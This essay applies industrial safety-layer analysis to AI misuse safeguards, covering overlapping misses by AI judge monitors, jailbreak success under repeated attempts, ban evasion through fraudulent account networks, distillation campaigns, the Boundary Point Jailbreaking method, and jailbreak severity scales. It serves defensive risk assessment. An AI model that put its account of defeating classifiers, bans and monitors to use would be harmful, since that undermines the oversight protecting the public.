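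Two of the AI judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. Both missed the same 5.2%, compared with about 1.1% if their misses had been independent, so the pair would get a credit of about 19 instead of 90. By the beta-factor formula, about 46% of each judge's misses had a common cause. The pattern matcher missed 13.4%, slightly more than either judge. But when Yang paired it with one of them, the pair missed only 1.3%, which would support a credit of 80 and is close to the 1.4% that independence predicts.

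Using models from different companies did not make the layers fully independent. Yang calculates how many fully independent layers would produce the same result as a given pair, and a judge from OpenAI combined with one from the Chinese company DeepSeek was equivalent to only 1.26 such layers. Duran and Johnson suggest that buying industrial control and safety systems from different suppliers probably rules out common-cause failures, because the suppliers have different staff, knowledge and manufacturing. AI companies differ in these ways too, but their models still tended to miss the same actions.

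The good result for the pattern matcher needs more caution because it rests on only seven actions that both safeguards missed, and Yang's formal tests did not establish that the two were independent. Every safeguard missed most of a set of dangerous commands from another research team, and on that set, pairs that included the pattern matcher were about halfway between independence and complete overlap. Nobody in the study adapted their actions to get past the safeguards. An independent safeguard can also be inaccurate. The pattern matcher missed 53% of dangerous actions on cloud-computing tasks, which the standard patterns did not cover.

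Making one layer more accurate may not help the stack at all. When Yang added patterns for cloud computing, the matcher's overall miss rate fell by a fifth, but the AI judges as a group were already catching all the additional actions it caught. A provider that reported only the matcher's improvement would have misled readers about its overall safety.

One judge's result depended on how Yang counted human review, because the judge often referred dangerous actions to a person instead of blocking them. It missed 1.4% if those referrals count as catches, a credit of about 70, and 9.8% if they count as misses, a credit of about 10. The credit of 70 is justified only if a reviewer reliably stops the action in time.

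Alotaibi and Ahmed found that even different kinds of safeguards had overlapping failures. Besides the probe, their stack included a filter for unusual text, a system prompt that encouraged refusals, and a separate model that classified requests and replies. Much of the overlap came from the requests, because some harmful answers were easy to get from Vicuna whichever safeguard was in place. Accounting for this removed 71% of the correlation among the six safeguards other than the separate classifier. On Llama 2, a more cautious model, it removed only 34%.

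They also attacked the safeguards in combination. Without the separate classifier, which provided most of the protection, the remaining six let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. Based on the requests that had defeated all six in separate tests, the expected rate was 47%, so combining the safeguards produced less than half of the expected improvement over the best one. Multiplying the six attack success rates would have given about 14%, which is far too low partly because each rate already reflects the model's own refusals, so the multiplication counts them six times.

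These figures come from a small, weakly trained model, and most of the safeguards barely reduced the attack's success even on their own. They are poor estimates for Claude, but they show how far a stack of safeguards can fall short of the performance predicted from its individual layers.

### The case for layering flawed safeguards

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) take a more favourable view of layering in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*. The report says that combining safeguards is worthwhile because no current technique is reliable on its own. It compares safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where a hazard gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. It recommends combining measures from different stages: training, controls on the finished product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to withstand harm.

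This argument does not require full independence. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a second safeguard reduces the number of successful attacks whenever it blocks something the first lets through. In Yang's study, a crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions, so on its own it would receive a credit of less than 1.2. Yet for each group of three AI judges, the list caught two or three of the actions that the group had failed to stop. A list like this costs little to run, and a provider could reasonably keep it even if an analyst gave it no credit.

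A weak layer can also reduce risk more than a strong one if its failures overlap less with those of existing layers. If a provider has a classifier with a PFD of 0.1 and adds a second that is equally good but shares half its failures, the combined PFD is 0.0525. If it instead adds an independent safeguard with a PFD of 0.3, the combined PFD is 0.03. Dung and Mai similarly argue that research should often favour less reliable techniques if their failures overlap less with those of existing ones.

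Bengio and colleagues do not estimate how far the holes in different safeguards overlap, so their argument supports using several safeguards but not giving them any particular amount of credit. Adding layers can also cause more false trips. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 100 harmless requests to Vicuna, the bare model refused 8. Tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 different requests between them. All seven together refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone.

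## Failure probability when the demand comes from an adversary

Even when layers are fully independent of each other, multiplying their failure probabilities assumes that demands don't depend on whether the layers are working. For example, petrol rises too high in a tank because a gauge has stuck or someone has miscalculated the free space, and this happens no more often in tanks whose shut-off valve is stuck. If one valve in 100 is stuck, the shut-off fails in about one in 100 of these cases, a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01. But a saboteur who could inspect all 100 tanks would overfill the one with the stuck valve, so the PFD against the saboteur is 1.

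AI users can search for a weak point by trying one wording after another. Suppose that 1% of the possible wordings of a harmful request get past a classifier. For people who ask once, in whatever words come to mind, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.01. Someone who tries 500 wordings at random has about a 99% chance of finding at least one that works. A skilled attacker would probably need fewer attempts, because they don't choose wordings at random.

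Classifier failures also spread, unlike valve failures. If 10,000 tanks each have a shut-off with a PFD of 0.01, about 100 shut-offs are broken at any time and the other 9,900 tanks are safe. An AI provider runs the same classifier for all its users, so a published universal jailbreak works for everyone who reads about it until the provider blocks it, much as a common-cause failure disables several layers at once.

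A long-run average can hide this difference. Suppose a universal jailbreak circulates for 1% of the year and the classifier catches everything the rest of the time. The classifier's PFD averaged over the year is 0.01, the same as the valve's. But attackers hear about the jailbreak and make more attempts while it works. If attempts are 20 times as frequent during that time, about 17% of the year's attempts will succeed, and the classifier's credit is 6 instead of 100.

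### Repeated attempts and extra accounts

Bans are meant to stop attackers from searching for as long as they like. How well they do so depends on how many accounts one person can get, as an invented example shows. Suppose each attempt at misuse has a 0.001 chance of success, and a detector flags each attempt with a probability of 0.9, whether or not it succeeds. With no bans, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

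1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%.

A PFD of 0.001 would justify a risk reduction credit of 1,000 for a single attempt, but most attackers willing to try 1,000 times would succeed.

Suppose the provider closes an account after its third flag. An account then lasts an average of 3 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 3.3 attempts, so the chance of success before the ban is about 0.33%. For someone with only one account, the ban cuts the risk by a factor of about 190. Someone with m accounts can carry on after each ban, and their chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.0033)ᵐ.

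| Accounts per attacker | Average number of attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.33% |
| 3 | 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 333 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 3,333 | 96% |

Only the number of accounts changes from row to row, and the provider controls that number through identity checks and other sign-up barriers. A check that held each person to three accounts would keep the chance of success at 1%, while a sign-up process that required only a new email address might allow hundreds of accounts. An assessor therefore can't credit a ban without evidence of how hard it is for a banned user to open another account.

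Even these figures understate the attacker's chance of success, because they hold the probabilities constant and assume that attempts are independent. Attackers learn from refusals. If the chance of success per attempt rises to 0.01 after the first 50 accounts, an attacker with 100 accounts has an 84% chance of succeeding, not 28%. Attackers may also learn what triggers a flag. If the flag rate falls from 0.9 to 0.3, an account lasts ten attempts on average, and 100 accounts are enough to bring the chance of success back to the original 63%. After the first success, the attacker can reuse the method, so the next attempt is far more likely to work.

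Dependence between attempts can help the defender, since an attacker with only one idea may fail 1,000 times for the same reason. But well-resourced attackers try many ideas and keep the ones that work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an AI lab that wanted to extract Claude's hidden reasoning to train its own model. The lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. The vast majority failed, and the lab then ran a larger campaign with the techniques that had worked. A detector's average success rate on the tests would have been almost useless for predicting its performance against that campaign.

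### Fraudulent accounts and a banned user who returned

A company could easily obtain the 1,000 accounts in the example. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three AI labs (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax), which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. The labs got access through proxy services, which resell Claude through large networks of such accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, a new one took its place. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

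Those totals give an average of nearly 700 exchanges per account, compared with 3.3 attempts in the example. One reason for the gap is that a distillation request can look harmless on its own, so a detector is less likely to flag it than a request for ransomware. The campaigns are good evidence of how many accounts a well-funded organisation can obtain, but not of how often those accounts could have extracted something dangerous. A lone criminal has less money, but the large proxy network also carried unrelated customers' requests, which suggests that a small buyer could use such a service without building one.

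Banning accounts in bulk did not stop the largest campaign, which Anthropic attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba. When Anthropic banned the first of their two main pools of fraudulent accounts, which contained nearly 5,000, they quickly moved their traffic to the second. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges from the campaign between May and July 2026. It now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against those accounts together. It can also demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts whose holders do not provide it.

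An identity check is less effective against an attacker who uses someone else's account. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's API key, the credential that lets its software use an AI service, and used it for about three weeks. The company was a genuine customer, so it could have passed an identity check.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that by October new methods had cut the data harvested through distillation by around 90 to 99%, which would be a factor of 10 to 100 if the reduction held. A 90% cut to a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still leave about 15 million exchanges, almost as many as the three labs' February total. The estimate can cover only the harvesting that Anthropic knows about, and the factor could shrink as the labs adapt.

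Ordinary users can also return after a ban. AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports one confirmed case. On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June, after an automated system detected it and staff reviewed it. She also had a second account, despite systems meant to stop banned users from opening new ones. OpenAI discovered it only after the police released her name.

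The motive for the killings remains unclear, and one case is not enough to estimate how often banned users return. But it shows that a banned user can return without the provider noticing. Until the police named the attacker, the June ban would have looked like a success in OpenAI's records. To know how well its bans work, a provider needs a way to look for people who have returned, because it can't find them by looking at the closed accounts.

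### Measuring delay instead of failure

If a persistent attacker will probably succeed eventually, it may be more useful to ask how long that takes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds an assessment around that question. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. This one concerns a hypothetical developer whose model could help people cause large-scale harm by one particular route. It considers attackers with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who each spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

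Experts on that route first write a set of harmful requests representative of what such a person would need to ask. A red team, which the developer pays to attack its safeguards, then tries to get useful answers to them. Its members may word the requests however they like, take them in any order, and use whatever a novice could find or buy. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). This gives a curve for each tester, showing requests fulfilled against hours spent evading the safeguards.

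The developer tests bans separately. If testers kept losing their accounts, they would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results would be more erratic. In the main test, the developer therefore leaves their accounts open, tells them when they would have been banned, and adds a penalty to their recorded time for each ban. A second red team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open another account. If a tester spends 40 hours on jailbreaks and would have been banned ten times, and each new account takes six hours, the recorded time is 100 hours.

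Bans delay an attacker by the time it takes to open new accounts, which depends on the identity checks. In the example with three flags per account, an attacker needs about 208 accounts for an even chance of success. Opening them takes about 17 hours if each account takes five minutes, and about 416 hours, or more than ten working weeks, if each takes two hours.

The last step is an "uplift model", which turns the delay into an estimate of risk. For any version of the AI system, the expected harm per year is

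risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) describes how attempts are distributed by length. The integral is the average chance of success over all attempts. The developer calculates the risk with no AI assistant and again with the safeguarded one, and the difference is the uplift, the extra harm that comes from releasing the system.

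The value of p(t) depends on the red team's results. Suppose that a novice makes Q requests a day, and that evading the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) days in total. The novice then needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success that would take r/Q days without safeguards. The safeguards don't change the novice's eventual chance of success, so they reduce risk only because some people give up before succeeding.

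Some invented figures show how much the benefit of safeguards then depends on novices' persistence. Suppose novices make ten attempts a year. Each attempt needs 100 requests at five a day, and anyone who completes them has a 10% chance of success. Without safeguards, the work takes 20 days, and half of the novices last that long, giving 0.5 successes a year. Safeguards add 40 days. If only one novice in ten lasts 60 days, successes fall to 0.1 a year. If there would have been 0.04 successes a year without an AI assistant, the safeguards have cut the uplift from 0.46 to 0.06, a factor of nearly 8. But if three novices in ten last 60 days, the uplift falls only to 0.26, a factor of less than 2, even though the red team's measurement is the same in both cases.

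### After release

This method requires testing to continue after launch, because many more people look for jailbreaks once a model is public. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that keeps its red team working throughout deployment, with access to any jailbreaks that appear online or on black markets. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access to the model.

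To test whether responding within a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that appears on a chosen day and makes the model behave as if it had no safeguards. Novices start their attempts at random times. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to rise above the limit, so a one-month response is in time. The risk rises slowly because novices still need weeks or months to finish their work after the jailbreak appears. There would be no such delay if one answer were enough to cause the harm, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem.

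They list six assumptions behind the uplift model, "some of which are false", and say that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This looks feasible for some of the assumptions. For example, the model assumes that people blocked by safeguards keep making the same requests in the same order. A developer could allow for more flexible attackers by letting the red team start with the easiest requests, as it does here.

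Two other assumptions are harder to correct: the model has a fixed number of attempts spread evenly over the year, and it treats each attempt as independent. The simulation also assumes that publishing a jailbreak does not change how often people try. But news of a jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and people already trying could share what they learn. A developer can allow for this by entering a higher number of attempts, but whether the estimate is safe then depends on a guess about how many people a jailbreak would attract.

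The model also assumes that an AI assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. A patient assistant might affect risk in other ways, such as by persuading a nervous novice that the project is feasible. The distribution of persistence comes from expert judgement too, since researchers cannot survey people planning mass murder about how many weeks they would keep working. Finally, the red team testing the bans cannot break the law. Clymer and colleagues have experts adjust for illegal methods, but the proxy networks that attack Claude rely on stolen cards and credentials, so this adjustment may affect the estimate more than the red team's measurements do.

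### Fable 5's launch tests

Anthropic's stated goal for Fable 5, to make any remaining universal jailbreaks slow and costly, also concerns delay. The evidence it published at launch is encouraging but does not measure that delay directly. An external bug bounty, which paid researchers to report flaws, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Outside red-teaming organisations also found none that worked on long agentic tasks. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one during a brief initial testing period.

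A total of 1,000 hours could mean that 100 people spent ten hours each, in which case nobody came close to the two weeks that Clymer and colleagues' novices invest. The result would be much better evidence about determined attackers if five people had spent 200 hours each. The total equals about 25 working weeks for one person, and the public could exceed it on the first day if 10,000 curious users each spent an hour trying. A curve for each tester would also show partial successes, such as how many individual requests they got fulfilled without finding a method that worked for everything.

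The British institute's result deserves more weight than its wording suggests. The institute made only partial progress towards a jailbreak, and its staff are skilled. But Clymer and colleagues, half of whom worked at the institute, want red teams to be more competent than the attackers they stand in for, so that the measured delay is a cautious estimate. When a strong team makes progress quickly, a developer should be slow to assume that the delay is long.

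In another test, one of Anthropic's external partners sent Fable 5 single-message requests for help with planning a cyberattack, developing exploits or evading defences. The model complied with none of them, whether or not the partner used one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The partner rated Fable 5's safeguards against harmful cyber requests the most robust of any model it had tested. This is good evidence that the safeguards stop people who copy a technique from the internet, but weaker evidence that they stop someone who invents a new one, because Anthropic may have trained its classifiers against published techniques.

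The US order that led to Fable 5's suspension in June came three days after the model's release. Anthropic believed that the government was reacting to a narrow potential jailbreak. The suspension showed that a provider can withdraw a model from all users far faster than the one month assumed in the safety case. Anthropic later opened a public programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, which resembles the continuous red team. It also pointed out that developers and governments had no agreed scale for a jailbreak's severity, so they could disagree about whether a finding justified a shutdown.

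The September misuse report, which covers cases Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, adds some evidence from real attackers. None of its cyberattack cases involved Fable or Mythos models. But Fable 5 was available for only about two of those nine months, and the report includes only misuse that Anthropic noticed.

One case suggests that the delay does discourage people. The Chinese company Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities to train its own model, and Anthropic says Zhipu gave up after the safeguards degraded the attacks. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards weaker. Unlike petrol stopped by a shut-off valve, an adversary can look for a weaker safeguard elsewhere. Fable's safeguards worked for Fable, but they prevented less harm overall than they blocked there.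 In an uplift model, those alternatives belong in the estimate of what attackers could achieve without Fable.

### Khlaaf's objection

Some safety engineers doubt that these failures can have a meaningful probability. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that hardware safety methods do not suit AI because those methods assume that failures are random. Engineers can predict hardware failures from records of how often a type of component breaks and how long it takes to repair. Software does not wear out. It fails whenever circumstances expose a mistake in its design, and it keeps failing in those circumstances until someone changes the design.

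Industry already handles ordinary software differently for this reason, with standards that require more rigorous development methods when a safety function has to provide more risk reduction. Khlaaf argues that this solution does not work for machine learning either. Many of the methods, such as formal verification (a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification), have no developed equivalent for learned models. Even careful design can't determine what a model will learn, because it controls only the learning process.

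A classifier that has learned to miss a certain kind of request has that weakness from the day the provider installs it, and the only uncertainty is whether a user will find it. Such a system can still have a meaningful failure rate. A spellchecker that always misses the same words, for example, has a measurable error rate on newspaper articles because the mix of words in newspapers is fairly stable. Similarly, a classifier's tested miss rate can be a reasonable estimate for people who ask for something forbidden in plain words and leave when refused. It is no longer a reasonable estimate when attackers choose their requests to exploit the classifier's weaknesses.

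Khlaaf also objects to how AI developers use the term "red teaming". In cybersecurity, it means staging an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers often use it to mean probing a model for harmful answers, which Khlaaf considers closer to stress testing. A jailbreak bounty is mostly the latter kind of test. It can find a weakness in a classifier without showing how soon the provider would have noticed a criminal exploiting it.

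Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but believe that "an uncertain model is generally more helpful than no model at all". Even without a model, the developer has to decide whether to release the system, and writing down the assumptions at least lets other people challenge them. A rough upper bound can also be enough to decide. If the tolerable risk is 1 in 1,000 a year and the estimate is 1 in 100,000, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10 without changing the decision. If the estimate is 1 in 2,000, the same error could mean that the actual risk is above the tolerable level.

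This reply is convincing only where the estimate is an upper bound. If the estimate is a guess that could be too high or too low, multiplying it by the PFDs of other layers makes it look more exact than it is. An upper bound also stops being valid when someone publishes a jailbreak that the red team missed, so it needs a date.

Khlaaf's remedy is to state the conditions under which an AI system should work before assessing its risks, as developers of self-driving cars specify the roads and weather their vehicles can handle. Clymer and colleagues do something similar by limiting their case to one route to harm and to novices with less than $30,000. Within those limits, a rough bound on delay is more useful than a PFD borrowed from hardware, but the bound would not cover an organisation that could use 24,000 accounts.

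## Proof testing, changes and authorised overrides

Any estimate of how well a safeguard works goes out of date. In a chemical plant, an automatic shut-off valve may stand idle for years, and a seized valve looks the same from outside as a working one. Plants therefore run proof tests, which are periodic tests meant to reveal hidden failures that would stop a protection layer from working when needed. A technician simulates a dangerous level at the gauge, checks that the valve closes fully and in time, and repairs whatever has failed.

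### Hidden failures and the test interval

Staff notice some failures at once, such as a shut-off that closes for no reason and stops the plant. Others stay hidden. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the chance of a hidden failure grows with time until someone finds and repairs it. If hidden failures occur at a rate of λ a year, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) t years after a successful test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt while it is small. It starts at zero and climbs until the next test, after an interval T, so that

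average PFD = λ × T ÷ 2.

In *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, Green and Bell (2017) explain why the test interval is divided by two. A fault occurs, on average, midway between two tests, so it stays hidden for half the interval.

Suppose a shut-off suffers 0.1 hidden failures a year. With yearly tests, its average PFD is 0.05, a credit of 20. With monthly tests, it is about 0.004, a credit of 240. The shut-off fails just as often, but each failure now stays hidden for two weeks on average instead of six months.

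These figures hold only if the test finds every kind of hidden failure. Green and Bell call the share it finds the proof test coverage. Technicians miss failures when they test outside normal operating conditions or don't check that a valve closes completely, and HSE points out that testing some parts would destroy them, such as the canisters of powder that suppress explosions. Suppose the monthly test finds 90% of the failures and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years. The average PFD is then

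(0.9 × 0.1 × 1/12 ÷ 2) + (0.1 × 0.1 × 10 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.054.

Nearly all of it comes from failures that the monthly test cannot find. The result is slightly worse than with a perfect yearly test, and testing weekly would lower it only to 0.051.

Attackers' methods change, and so does the model a classifier guards, even though the classifier itself does not wear out. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method the UK AI Security Institute developed in February 2026. An attacker who can see only a model's replies normally learns little from a refusal, because it does not show how close the attempt came. With the institute's method, the attacker adds random distortion to a batch of harmful prompts until some get through, and uses the share that gets through as a score. The attacker then gradually removes the distortion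 while adjusting the attack text to keep the score high, and ends with readable prompts that work across the batch and often beyond it.

When somebody invents a method like this, a classifier that worked the day before may fail even though nothing has changed on the provider's servers. The provider may not notice, even when people exploit the weakness. For example, Claude's assessments of its own conversations caught misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, and Zhang and colleagues report that the company used these assessments to improve its other classifiers. Those classifiers had been failing on real demands for an unknown length of time.

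### How many tests support a claim

The formula for the average PFD needs a failure rate, and nobody has a reliable one for jailbreaks that do not exist yet. A provider can instead send its safeguards many test requests and count the misses. If the true PFD is p, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the PFD is no higher than p, the provider needs enough successful tests to bring that chance down to 5%:

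n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| PFD claimed | Credit | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Supporting a claimed PFD takes roughly 3 divided by the PFD tests with no misses, so claiming a PFD ten times lower requires ten times as many tests. Plants apply a simpler rule to safeguards that depend on people. *LOPA in Action* (Bridges and Casarez, 2020) calls for a site that claims a PFD of 0.1 for an operator's response to keep records showing that staff acted correctly and in time in 90% of drills, or 99% for a PFD of 0.01.

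An AI provider can automatically send 2,995 test requests in a short time, whereas no plant will close a large valve 2,995 times to test it. But the tests have to resemble real demands. Suppose a classifier blocks all of 299 plainly worded requests for malware. That supports a credit of 100 against people who ask plainly. If one real attempt in ten uses a jailbreak that always works, the PFD could be as high as 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1, or 0.109, which supports a credit of only about 9. The tests must also be independent, because 2,995 rewordings of a single request are closer to one test than to 2,995.

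### Bounties, red teams and government testers

A bounty gives researchers a reason to report jailbreaks, but it does not usually record how many attempts failed or how varied they were. Although one serious report can refute a claimed PFD, a lack of reports is not enough to establish it, partly because capable people may not have taken part.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) criticises how AI developers handle reports of jailbreaks. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must apply and sign an agreement not to disclose their findings without the company's consent. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has fixed. Both companies grade submissions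 against criteria that the researchers cannot see. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer the programme for cyber jailbreaks that Anthropic opened for Fable 5 in the summer. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

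Red-teaming produces larger totals. According to CNAS, testers of Anthropic's defences in January 2026 made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Putting that number into the formula would give a PFD of about 0.000015 and a credit of 66,000, which no engineer should accept. Testers did find narrower jailbreaks, so the count of zero applies only to universal ones. The attempts were also not independent, because people build each attempt on the last. A month later, the British institute published a stronger attack method. Automated red-teaming has the same limits, although a provider can easily repeat it after every change. Its coverage depends on which methods its designers thought to include.

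Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* comes closer to measuring a PFD. The company estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, using attacks from its public competitions and test questions kept private so that developers cannot train on them. In November 2026 it reported 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Taken at face value, those rates would allow credits of about 70 and 18 against one attempt of that kind. Someone who made 50 independent attempts at 1.4% each would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

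In July, FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that an attacker could break Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, whereas the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. The cost helps an analyst decide which attackers a safeguard will discourage, but it can't be used directly in a LOPA multiplication.

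Government testers have skill and early access, and they do not sell the model. Their published results are more useful for limiting a claim than for supporting one. The British institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Anthropic's launch summary for Fable 5 mentioned only the institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak. CNAS, citing the model's documentation, adds that the institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's safeguards in June and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". An analyst cannot turn that judgement into a credit without the number of attempts and misses.

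### The suspension of Fable 5

The most prominent test of Fable 5's safeguards came from outside these programmes. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Within days, US officials learned of the Amazon researchers' bypass, in which Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote a demonstration exploit for one of them. CNAS says researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model.

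On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The US government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. According to CNAS, the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Officials attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic described a potential narrow jailbreak and said it had received only verbal evidence of it.

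Anthropic later reviewed the report with Amazon and the government, and tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work.

These comparisons are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little help. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because they do not show what it might have unlocked if aimed at a harder target. They also come from the company whose product was offline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate severity, since admitting a serious jailbreak harms their reputation. CNAS, writing on 26 June while Fable 5 was still suspended, considered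 the severity unresolved and criticised the government for having no standing process. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive jailbreak reports, reproduce the attacks and try them on other companies' models.

Over about two weeks Anthropic trained the new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also caused more false trips. In the remaining cases, the company said, the model might give information too general to help an attacker. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

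The 99% figure is like the result of a retest after a repair. If it rests on enough varied trials, it could support a risk reduction credit of about 100 against that one technique, but it doesn't help an analyst estimate how well the classifier will perform against the next one.

Whether Fable 5 failed depends on the pass mark. Green and Bell want a proof test procedure to specify in advance the level at which the device should act, the tolerance, and what counts as a pass. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something its classifiers were supposed to block, so it failed if the test is whether the classifiers block what they are meant to. If the test is whether an attacker gains an ability that other models do not offer, Anthropic's results suggest that it passed. The company and the government had not agreed in advance which standard applied.

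### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for such disputes, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores.

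| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

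A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0. Otherwise, the total of the four scores sets the minimum level. Assessors may raise the level, for example if no fix is available soon or if one output is dangerous enough on its own, but they may not lower it. This limits a developer's freedom to play down a finding, although somebody still has to choose the four scores.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell. On Anthropic's own evidence, Amazon's bypass would probably rate at or near CJS-0 for the same reason.

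It makes sense to grade a jailbreak by what it adds to an attacker's options, but this means one company's weak safeguards can lower the severity rating of another company's failures. Suppose a jailbreak of Fable 5 yields an exploit that an attacker could also get by spending $300 to jailbreak a rival model. Anthropic's draft compares jailbreaks with resources that are already available, such as scanners and public exploit frameworks, and assessors could argue either way about whether the rival model counts as one. If they always counted it, every developer could rate jailbreaks of its own model as minor while the exploit remained available from all of them.

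CNAS proposes different axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Three of these overlap with Anthropic's. Depth is whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long agentic task. It matters in hacking, where an attacker may need the model's help for hours. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that by November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed its own rating, modelled on the CVSS scores that security staff use for software vulnerabilities. It grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

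A severity rating describes how bad one failure is, not how often failures happen, so it is not a PFD. But a provider could use it to set the missing pass mark by announcing, before it runs its 299 tests, that any bypass rated CJS-2 or above counts as a miss.

### Time to find and fix a bypass

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It also said in June that it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to publish how long each developer takes to fix jailbreaks. An assessor needs those figures because the time a layer spends broken counts towards its PFD.

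Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier works for 60 days before a serious bypass appears. The provider runs a thorough test every 15 days, so it finds the bypass after 7.5 days on average, and then takes 14 days to train and release a better classifier. The bypass is therefore open for 21.5 days out of every 81.5, or 26% of the time. If it lets every attacker through, the average PFD is at least 0.26 and the credit is below 4, even if the classifier catches everything on the other days.

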